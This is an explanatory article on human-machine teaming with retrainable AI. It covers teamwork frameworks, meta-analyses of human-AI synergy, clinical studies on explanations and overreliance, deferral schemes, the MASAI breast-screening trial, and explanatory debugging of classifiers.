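# Human-machine teaming with AI that users and designers can retrain

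## What is human-machine teaming, and what makes a system retrainable?

In human-machine teaming, one or more people and one or more AI systems carry out a task or reach a decision together. The AI system may be a program that scores X-rays, a drone that searches a hillside with a rescue crew, or a language model that drafts a treatment plan for a doctor to edit. Researchers also use the terms "human-AI teaming" and "human-autonomy teaming", mostly for the same thing. They usually have high-stakes work in mind, such as medicine, aviation, defence and disaster response, although many of their experiments use video games.

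The machine in a human-machine team may stay as its makers delivered it, or it may be retrained. Retraining means changing a model's learned behaviour after its first training, through new data, feedback or direct editing. Users correct the model's output and its reasons, and developers train new versions and decide which to release. The people who work with the machine then also have to keep up with how it has changed.

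### Advice and joint action

The word "team" covers very different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) collects 53 papers reporting experiments on human-AI teams. In one experiment, a person compares a face with a record while a recognition program recommends whether to open the door. In another, a human pilot and a human photographer fly reconnaissance missions with an AI navigator, and nobody can swap roles.

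In an advice team, like the pair at the door, the machine makes a recommendation and a person decides. In a joint-action team, like the air crew, people and machines act over many steps, each responding to what the others have just done. Advice teams are the largest cluster in the review, with 18 studies, or about a third. By a count of the review's coding table, team members worked in sequence in 22 of the 54 studies and had some kind of back-and-forth in the other 32 (one paper reported two studies). One author did all the coding, so these shares are approximate.

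The two forms also allow different experimental comparisons. In a typical advice team, either member could do the task alone, so researchers can test for augmentation, where the team performs better than the human alone, or synergy, where it performs better than either member alone. Results for both are mixed. A joint-action team often has no such baseline, because no single member can fly the plane, navigate and take the photographs.

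Hughes and Habli add that a team usually lasts for more than one interaction. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) treats this duration as what separates a teammate from a tool. Retraining also requires repeated interaction, because someone who uses a system only once never finds out what a correction did.

### Observable, predictable, directable

What should the people in a team be able to expect of the machine? Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, give three requirements, which they developed for robots. A hospital ward with a program that warns of deteriorating patients can illustrate them:

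- Observability: others can see the machine's status and what it knows about the task. The screen shows that the program last received a blood pressure reading four hours ago.
- Predictability: others can rely on its actions when they plan their own. A nurse knows that the alarm sounds at the same score by night as by day.
- Directability: others can change what it does. A doctor switches the alarm off for a dying patient who now receives only comfort care.

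The earlier *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) listed only observability and directability. Johnson and colleagues also make the requirements mutual, so the machine has to register signals from people as well as send its own. They ask for only as much of each property as the work needs, because too much information can do as much harm as too little. To show what happens without these properties, they cite a field study of scientists working with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, lacked the context to sort out problems, and wondered why it had made certain decisions.

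None of this requires a machine that learns. Retraining is a strong form of directability because it affects every later patient who resembles the one that prompted it, whereas switching off an alarm affects only one patient. But retraining may also make a system less predictable. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) warned that this could happen as agents become more adaptable. They thought operators might then hesitate to adapt their own habits to a system that keeps adapting to them.

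### Models, training and explanations

Suppose the hospital wants its program to estimate which patients will deteriorate within twelve hours. The core of the program is a model, a rule that turns inputs into an output. Here the inputs are heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and age, and the output is the probability that the patient will deteriorate. The rule contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them.

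Developers start from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The model produces a probability for each patient, and a penalty measures how far that probability was from the actual outcome. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the total penalty, and repeats these steps many times. In symbols, if *f* is the model, *w* its parameters, *x* a patient's measurements and *y* the outcome (1 for deterioration, 0 for none), training looks for the *w* that minimizes the sum of *L*(*f*(*x*, *w*), *y*) over all the patients, where *L* is the penalty. The developers then test the model on records they had kept out of training, since a model can closely fit the cases it was trained on and still do badly on new ones.

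Retraining runs that search again with something changed. The developers might add last year's records or raise the penalty for missing a patient who deteriorates. If the model is small, they may edit the rule directly. Telling a chatbot to keep its answers short is not retraining, because the instruction affects the conversation but doesn't change the model's parameters.

How far a person can inspect the result depends on the kind of model. A small decision tree might check whether the breathing rate is above 24 and, if so, whether the systolic blood pressure is below 100, and raise the alarm if both are true. A nurse could work through it by hand. This is an interpretable, or white-box, model, which means a person can read its decision rule directly. A large neural network is a black-box model, which means its developers can print out every parameter, possibly billions of them, and still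 be unable to tell from them why the patient in bed 6 scored 8%.

An explanation is information that a system gives about why it produced an output. For the tree, the path through the questions is enough. For the neural network, developers need a separate method that analyzes the network and produces, for instance, a list of the measurements that raised or lowered the score. Because this list comes from a separate calculation, it can be wrong about the model even when the score is right. In their survey *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024) therefore count accuracy, completeness and robustness among the measures of a good explanation. They also distinguish the explanation from the interface that presents it, because audiences differ. A patient needs a simple explanation, a military pilot wants detail about the domain, and developers use explanations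 to debug and modify the model.

A deployed model may need changing even if it did well in every test before release. Conditions may change, for example when the hospital opens a cancer unit and the ward fills with patients unlike those in the old records. The hospital may also redefine the task, asking the model to predict who needs a senior doctor's review instead of who will go to intensive care. Or people may discover errors that the model had from the start. For example, it might give falsely low scores to patients on beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, because a lower pulse reduces the score even when the drug is the cause.

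### The user cycle and the designer cycle

That last fault illustrates the user cycle, the short loop in which a user sees the system's output and reasons, corrects it, and sees the change. The program scores a patient at 8% and shows a normal heart rate as its main reason. The nurse knows the patient takes a beta blocker, so she marks heart rate as uninformative for patients on that drug. Updating a decision tree can be a quick edit, whereas a neural network needs further training, perhaps on examples built from her correction. The program then shows a new score, and the nurse has to relearn how the system behaves.

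The relearning is easy to overlook. Over several months the nurse has formed a mental model of the program, an idea of how it behaves and when it errs. That model includes the belief that low scores mean little for patients on beta blockers. If she still discounts those scores after the correction, she ignores good advice. If she wrongly assumes that the correction also covered other drugs that slow the heart, she falls into overreliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is wrong.

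The designer cycle is the longer loop, which developers run over weeks or months:

1. They gather feedback, including users' corrections, complaints, cases in which staff overruled the program, and what later happened to the patients.
2. They train several candidate models, which may differ in their data, their settings or their type.
3. They test the candidates on cases that played no part in the training.
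4. They make a selection, that is, they choose which of the candidates, or versions of one model, to keep and use. Measured scores and human judgement can both enter into it.
5. They release the chosen model and, if they do the job properly, tell users what has changed.
6. They watch it in use, and what they find goes into the next round.

Accuracy is an incomplete guide when testing an updated model. Suppose the old model was right about 80 patients in 100 and the updated model is right about 85, including only 74 of the original 80. The updated model's compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the updated model also gets right, is 74/80, or 92.5%. The ward gains 11 correct answers but also gets 6 new errors in cases where the staff had learned to expect none.

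Feedback loops make it harder to monitor a model in use. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data from which it, or its successor, later learns. For example, when nurses act on an alarm and the patient recovers, the record shows a high risk score followed by no deterioration. A successor trained on that record may rate similar patients as safe.

The two cycles run at different speeds and affect each other. A correction that a nurse makes tonight may enter the training data for a release next spring, and that release may undo part of what she has learned about the ward's program. The nurse and its developer both control the program, but over different spans of time. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, describes similar layers of control over aircraft in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022). Automatic systems run the engines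 by the millisecond, pilots fly by the minute, and ground controllers and managers make decisions by the hour. Airline managers plan maintenance by the week, using data recorded in flight.

### Teammate or tool

Researchers have long disagreed over whether "teammate" is a sensible word for such a machine. Klein and colleagues took human teamwork as their standard and asked what automation would have to do to meet it. In their account, people who act jointly enter into a "Basic Compact", a largely tacit agreement to work together, which can mean relaxing their own short-term goals for the team's. They can predict and direct one another, and they maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, and repair it when it erodes. Klein and colleagues derived ten challenges for automation from this account. For example, a machine should be able to model its partners' intentions, reveal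 its own status and intentions, take part in negotiating goals, and help manage everyone's attention without overloading them.

An aircraft's automation can compensate for ice on a wing without any visible sign until it reaches the limit of its control authority. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to sound too early or too late.

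The article is more cautious about machine teammates than its title suggests. It argues that no automation available or foreseeable at the time could fully enter into the compact, though agents might eventually join a team in the way a young child or a novice does. Part of that judgement is now out of date, because language models can ask what a person meant and revise a plan in response. Fluent conversation does not settle the harder question of whether a machine can be party to a commitment.

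Shneiderman rejects the standard itself. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, quotes him urging designers to think of "powerful tool-like appliances" instead of autonomous teammates. According to the review, he believes the teammate metaphor blurs responsibility and leads designers to imitate human social behavior, while a tool behaves predictably and keeps the person in charge. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan has related worries about people treating robots as peers. In Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, he lists misuse that stems from emotional attachment, false expectations that the robot will take responsibility, and wrong beliefs about its purpose.

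In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants both to be high. He later gave the example of a programmable thermostat, which runs by itself and gives the homeowner more control over the temperature. He blames excessive automation for the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, but he also sees a danger in excessive human control, as when a driver speeds. When the NZ Herald reported on his proposal, Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, broadly agreed with it, while Missy Cummings of Duke University, who used his interface ideas in her teaching, denied that the two-dimensional model was new.

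The best reply to him comes from Johnson and colleagues, who want robots to behave less like teleoperated tools. They argue that dividing the work in advance is a problem because the team member better placed to do a task changes with the situation. Much of good teamwork is also unassigned help, such as mentioning that it has started to rain. A tool can have a warning light, but somebody has to foresee the need for it.

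Both camps want machines that people can understand, predict and direct, so the practical disagreement is mostly about initiative. A designer who follows Klein and colleagues might build a ward program that detects repeated overrides, waits until the nurse has finished giving out medicines, and then asks her why she made them. A program built on Shneiderman's principles would display the score and the reasons for it, and give her a control for discounting heart rate that she could use if she chose. In a retrainable system, this choice also determines whether the system may start a change in response to what it detects about its users, or whether only a person may. The 2004 warning about adaptable agents supports the tool view here, even though it comes from the other camp. The tool view seems to lose little in an advice team, because the person makes the decision anyway. Joint action leaves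 less time for instructions, so a machine that takes no initiative could considerably hurt the team's performance.

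## Do people and machines decide better together, and do explanations help?

Most of the evidence on augmentation and synergy comes from advice teams. In a typical experiment, one group of radiologists diagnoses a set of scans unaided, a model diagnoses the same scans, and a second group diagnoses them with the model's output on screen. Comparing the two groups tests for augmentation. Testing for synergy also requires the model's own score, which many studies leave out.

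### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments into one estimate. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment scored the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. Few of the machines were generative AI (systems that produce text or images, such as language models). *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first analysis. Its October 26, 2026 run has 1,955 results from 420 papers.

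The experiments measured performance in different units, such as percentage correct, minutes taken or a grade for quality. Both analyses therefore convert each result into Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ is the team's average score, *M*₂ is the average score of the group it is compared with, and *s* is the standard deviation pooled over the two groups, which measures how widely scores spread around their group's average. The factor *J*, roughly 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9) for *N* participants in total, corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate differences. With 40 participants it is 0.98. If unaided doctors average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 means that doctors with the machine average about 75.

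| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation, *g* (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy, *g* (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

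On average, people did better with the machine than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If the 2026 figures applied to the doctors' test, the team would score about five points above the doctors alone and three or four points below the better of the two.

The 2026 estimate of synergy is the less certain of the two results. It comes from 54 experiments, because fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes had a score for the AI alone, and researchers who report that score may run different kinds of studies from those who don't. The benchmark is also biased slightly against the team, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be inflated by chance, especially when the person and the machine are about equally good. Still, when Vaccaro and colleagues dropped eight outlying experiments, the estimate shrank only to −0.20.

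The results behind both averages vary widely. *I*², the estimated share of that variation due to real differences between experiments rather than chance, is above 92% in all four estimates, so a hospital can't predict its own results from the average.

In the 2024 data, one strong source of this variation was whether the person or the machine was better alone. Teams outperformed both members when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but fell well short of the machine when the machine was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a machine that was right 73% of the time in each of several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the machine, still below the machine's 73%. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the machine. The suggested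 reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

The type of task also mattered. Teams showed a loss when they chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but the gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues saw the possible gain as a reason to study generative AI. The 2026 average, which mixes both types of task, shows no improvement.

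In the 2026 data, people gained more from the AI when it was stronger than they were (*p* = 0.007), when the two divided the labor, for example by handling different subtasks (*p* = 0.005), and when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Dividing the labor was also associated with better synergy (*p* = 0.031). Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They tested each feature separately, did not correct for the number of tests, and could not separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. In 2024, neither explanations nor divided labor had made a significant difference, although only three of the 106 experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance.

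AI agents also did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from screening 15,495 records to extracting the numbers. At each stage, the researchers checked 30 papers, and an auditing agent built on another developer's model checked 30 more. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in nearly 10% of papers. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished.

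### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Some simple arithmetic explains why augmentation is common and synergy is rare. Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumor. Let *m* be the machine's accuracy, *a* the share of its right advice that the user accepts, and *r* the share of its wrong advice that the user rejects. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one yields the right one, so

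team accuracy = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

The team beats the machine when this is greater than *m*, which rearranges to

*r* > (1 − *a*) × *m* / (1 − *m*)

If the machine is 90% accurate, it is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and wrong in 100. A user who rejects 5% of the right advice throws away 45 correct answers. To come out ahead, the user has to catch more than 45 of the 100 errors, or over 45% of them. The fraction *m* / (1 − *m*) grows quickly as machines improve:

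| Machine's accuracy | Wrong advice to catch if the user rejects 2% of right advice | If the user rejects 5% | If the user rejects 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | over 5% | over 12% | over 23% |
| 80% | over 8% | over 20% | over 40% |
| 90% | over 18% | over 45% | over 90% |
| 95% | over 38% | over 95% | impossible |
| 99% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Improving on the person's score is much easier. Suppose the user would score 75% alone. With the 90% machine, a user who rejects 5% of the correct advice and catches none of the errors scores 85.5%. This is a large augmentation, 10.5 points above the user alone, even though the user's only effect was to lower the machine's score.

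When there are more than two possible answers, the user's job gets harder, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. In the bird task, a participant who accepted 95% of the right advice would have had to replace about three quarters of the wrong advice with correct answers to reach 90% accuracy. The formula also counts all errors equally. A hospital might reasonably accept a lower total score if its doctors catch the dangerous errors. In some fields, the law or ethics requires a human to make the decision, so augmentation is the relevant test.

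In practice, people working with a machine often go wrong even when its advice is right. In an early randomized trial with GPT-4, described in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?*, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. The median score was 76.3% with the chatbot and 73.7% with conventional resources, which was not a significant difference, while the model alone scored above 92%. The researchers had written the prompts for the solo test and thought this might partly explain the model's score, so some doctors may never have received advice that good.

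A study of ordinary people looking up symptoms found the same gap, as one of its researchers recounts in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Participants using a chatbot identified the right condition less often than those using their usual sources. The chatbots did well when given the full scenario directly, but in conversation, users left out details or overlooked the right diagnosis when the chatbot mentioned it.

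Experts can also discount good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a randomized study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with a model that outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. The model did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

Organizing the work better seems to help, up to a point. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of clinician-AI workflows for diagnosis, in which the AI gave either the first or second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, both workflows beat conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI were not shown to do better than the AI alone.

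### Do explanations improve that judgment?

An explanation could help users tell right advice from wrong by showing them where a model is weak. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023), a survey of experiments on the subject, notes that people often don't know how uncertain a model's prediction is, so they rely on it too much or too little. But explanations have to meet a demanding standard when the model is usually right. If it is 90% accurate, an explanation that makes users reject one more percentage point of its right advice must also make them catch nine more percentage points of its wrong advice to break even.

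Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable recent result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one image. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Neither the plain diagnosis nor the list improved scores significantly over the control group.

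However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain output and 65% for the first item on the list. When the researchers kept only the cases where the output was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this restriction removes the cases where help could matter most, and a regression that adjusted for the correctness of the output still favored the step-by-step format.

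They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Their figures on acceptance support this only in part:

| What radiologists saw | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five, first item | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

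The ranges reflect whether the explanation was sound. Radiologists who saw the argument clearly showed better judgment than those who saw the list. Compared with those who saw only the diagnosis, they accepted right advice more often and wrong advice about as often. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the argument for it was flawed, slightly more often than when the argument was sound, so they don't seem to have checked the reasoning very closely. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group.

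Citations are another way to show users what an answer is based on. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that finds passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook, uses them to answer questions, and shows them to the user. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

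The study reports enough counts to fill in the formula. They imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those 644 cases and with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, so the team was right in 608 decisions, or 82.6%. To beat CORA despite those 67 losses, the physicians would have had to correct at least 68 of its 92 errors (74%), but they corrected only 31 (34%).

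The citations affected whether physicians switched to CORA's answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Among physicians who had been wrong when CORA was right, 76.9% switched to its answer if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34.0% if they thought none did. Among those who had been right when CORA was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer if no source seemed to support CORA, but only 8 of 23 did so if one did. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians often did not notice when this was the case.

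This second comparison is small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to switch may have been more likely to think the sources supported it. No one reconsidered their answers without CORA, so some of the overall gain could come from reconsidering alone.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result for wrong advice. Physicians assessing rare blood disorders often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse after receiving a biased response from the model, and showing them the model's reasoning before another attempt did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 7 to nearly 7,000.

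These experiments largely confirm what researchers had found with older kinds of AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases and the output of a deliberately biased model. According to *AI Consilium*, the biased advice lowered diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the output did not eliminate the harm.

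Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reduced overreliance by making users think before they could rely on the machine, for example by having them decide first. The physicians in the CORA study also decided first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Deciding first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. If the machine is usually right, this lost benefit could easily outweigh the errors avoided.

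Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations help when they make the machine's answer easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Differences in how easily people can check the output probably account for much of the disagreement between studies. A doctor can check a box around a suspicious spot by looking at the spot, but checking a fluent argument about a rare blood disease may take as long as making the diagnosis.

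Clinical results fit this account. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) finds that machine assistance improved performance in bounded detection tasks. In one randomized trial of colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when a program pointed out possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it. Sánchez finds no such improvement in open-ended diagnosis and notes that wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

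The 2026 meta-analysis found that explanations are associated with greater augmentation, but this doesn't require better judgment. If the machine performs better than the person, anything that makes the person more compliant will raise the team above the person's own score, including an explanation that is equally persuasive when the machine is wrong. Only the share of wrong advice that users reject can show whether they are judging better, and the results on that measure in recent clinical studies are not very encouraging. Explanations may still be worth having because they show users what to correct in the model, but none of these experiments tested that use.

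### Deciding who decides

In most of the experiments above, the person has to judge every piece of advice. In learning to defer, the system instead sorts the cases, answering some itself and handing the rest to a person. Developers train the sorting rule on past cases for which they know the outcome, the machine's answer and the person's answer.

The training program counts one unit of loss for each case that the person or machine handling it gets wrong, plus *c* units for the person's time on each case sent to the person. The total is minimized by handing over a case when the person's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by more than *c*.

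Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are routine and 200 are unusual. The machine is right in 97% of the routine cases and 62% of the unusual ones, or 90% overall. The person is right in 90% of the routine cases and 80% of the unusual ones, or 88% overall. If the machine takes the routine cases and the person takes the unusual ones, they get 776 + 160 = 936 right, or 93.6%. This is better than either does alone, and nobody has to catch errors in the machine's advice.

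A simpler rule hands over every case in which the machine's confidence is low, but it ignores whether the person would do better. This matters in medicine, where the same cases are often hard for both. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave high-quality recommendations overall but did poorly in complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A confidence rule would hand these cases to clinicians, yet clinicians working on them without AI picked an optimal treatment, as scored by five sepsis experts, in only 47.1% of 225 decisions. Between them, they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, so the result of a handover would depend heavily on which clinician received it.

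The rule therefore needs data on both the people and the machine, and it goes out of date when either changes. A retrained model may become reliable on cases it used to hand over to people, or less reliable on some it used to keep. If staff lose skill on the cases they no longer see, the old estimates of their accuracy also become wrong.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a related scheme proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study of 227 radiologists. The AI would read the cases in which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's assessment only when they were unsure. He proposed this because the combination worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice from the AI made performance worse.

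### Divided work in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a cautious form of this division on about 106,000 women. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara (version 1.7) gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program therefore never cleared a woman by itself. It also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

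According to Sánchez, this reduced the reading workload by 44.2%, roughly what one would expect if about one examination in eight went to two readers. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the standard group.

More detections are not enough to show that screening has improved, since the AI group could have been finding harmless cancers while missing dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

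| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading would produce at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end is just below the limit of 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University announced 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (82 versus 93), but chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

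The statistical evidence for a difference in sensitivity is stronger (*p* = 0.031). Most of this difference comes from the additional detections, which raise sensitivity because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, could therefore explain part of the difference, since each of these cancers counts as a success. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

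MASAI shows that a hospital can cut the work of reading mammograms by nearly half without a detectable loss in screening performance. The trial took place in a real screening program and used patients' later diagnoses as the test, so it is much better evidence than any of the experiments with written cases. It isn't evidence of synergy, because the trial had no group in which the AI alone read the mammograms. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the examinations from that of marking suspicious areas.

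Any such division depends on the machine identifying which cases need more attention. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined a cohort in which version 1.7 of a screening model gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had a single reader, although some of them may not have been visible yet. Version 2.1 gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%), but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%).

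## How can a user correct a model by correcting its reasons?

An explanation that does little to help people judge a model's advice may still show them what to correct in the model. People usually correct a model by giving it a label, which is the right answer for one case. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, whose email program sorts messages into folders. Suppose it files a message from her colleague Bob about ice hockey under "project", and she moves it to "sports". The program now has another example of a sports message, but the label doesn't show whether the message belongs there because it mentions hockey or because Bob sent it. If the program learns to go by the sender, it will also file Bob's next message about the project under "sports". More labels would eventually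 correct this, but Alice may not have enough messages from Bob until after the hockey season.

Correcting labels doesn't help when a model is right for the wrong reason. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites the example of a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. These patients are actually at greater risk, but they did better because hospitals had given them better care. The recorded outcomes were accurate, so a doctor would have found no label to correct, but could have spotted the error at once by seeing how the model used asthma in its predictions.

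### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza and colleagues propose an alternative called explanatory debugging. The system explains each prediction, and the user corrects the system by changing the explanation. They give principles for both the explanations and the corrections.

An explanation should be sound (everything in it is true of the model) and complete (it covers everything the model uses). It should also not overwhelm the user, which is hard to combine with completeness. An explanation that shows only the ten most important of 10,000 inputs is incomplete, and one that presents a neural network as a decision tree is unsound. Kulesza and colleagues avoid much of this conflict by choosing a model simple enough to explain without simplifying it.

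A correction should be actionable, so that the user can make it on the explanation itself rather than through a separate control. It should be reversible, because users' corrections sometimes make predictions worse. The system should always honor it, because people stop correcting a device that seems to ignore them, as an earlier study of learning thermostats found. And the user should see even the small effects of each correction, because people learn how a system behaves by correcting it many times.

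The researchers built these principles into EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program. When the user selects a message, EluciDebug shows which words in the message counted toward each folder, how folder sizes affected the prediction, and how confident the prediction is. A separate chart lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for its importance to each folder. The user can drag a bar up or down, add or remove words, and undo any number of changes. Arrows then mark the predictions whose confidence rose or fell, and a gray background marks messages that have just switched folders. To keep the chart readable, the classifier starts with only the ten most informative words. In the researchers' tests, using up to 50 words did not make the classifier more accurate.

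### One correction in numbers

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. The probability that a message belongs to folder *c* is proportional to

Pr(*c*) × Pr(*w*₁ | *c*) × Pr(*w*₂ | *c*) × …

Here Pr(*c*) is the folder's share of all labeled messages, and there is one further factor for each counted word in the message. The probability of a word *w* in folder *c* is

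Pr(*w* | *c*) = (*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*)

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labeled messages, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. The smoothing term *p* is normally 1. It acts as one imaginary occurrence of each word, so that a word the folder has never contained doesn't get a probability of zero. In EluciDebug, the user can raise *p* for a word in a folder by dragging that word's bar up.

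Suppose the word "outage" occurs 4 times in the "urgent" folder and 2 times in the "routine" folder. The classifier uses 50 distinct words, and each folder contains 100 occurrences of them in total. The user thinks "outage" should count for more and drags its bar for "urgent", raising *p* from 1 to 11.

| | Probability in "urgent" | Probability in "routine" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1 + 4) / (50 + 100) = 3.33% | (1 + 2) / (50 + 100) = 2.00% | 1.67 |
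| After | (11 + 4) / (60 + 100) = 9.38% | 2.00% | 4.69 |

The ten imaginary occurrences also enter the total for "urgent", so every other word loses a sixteenth of its probability there.

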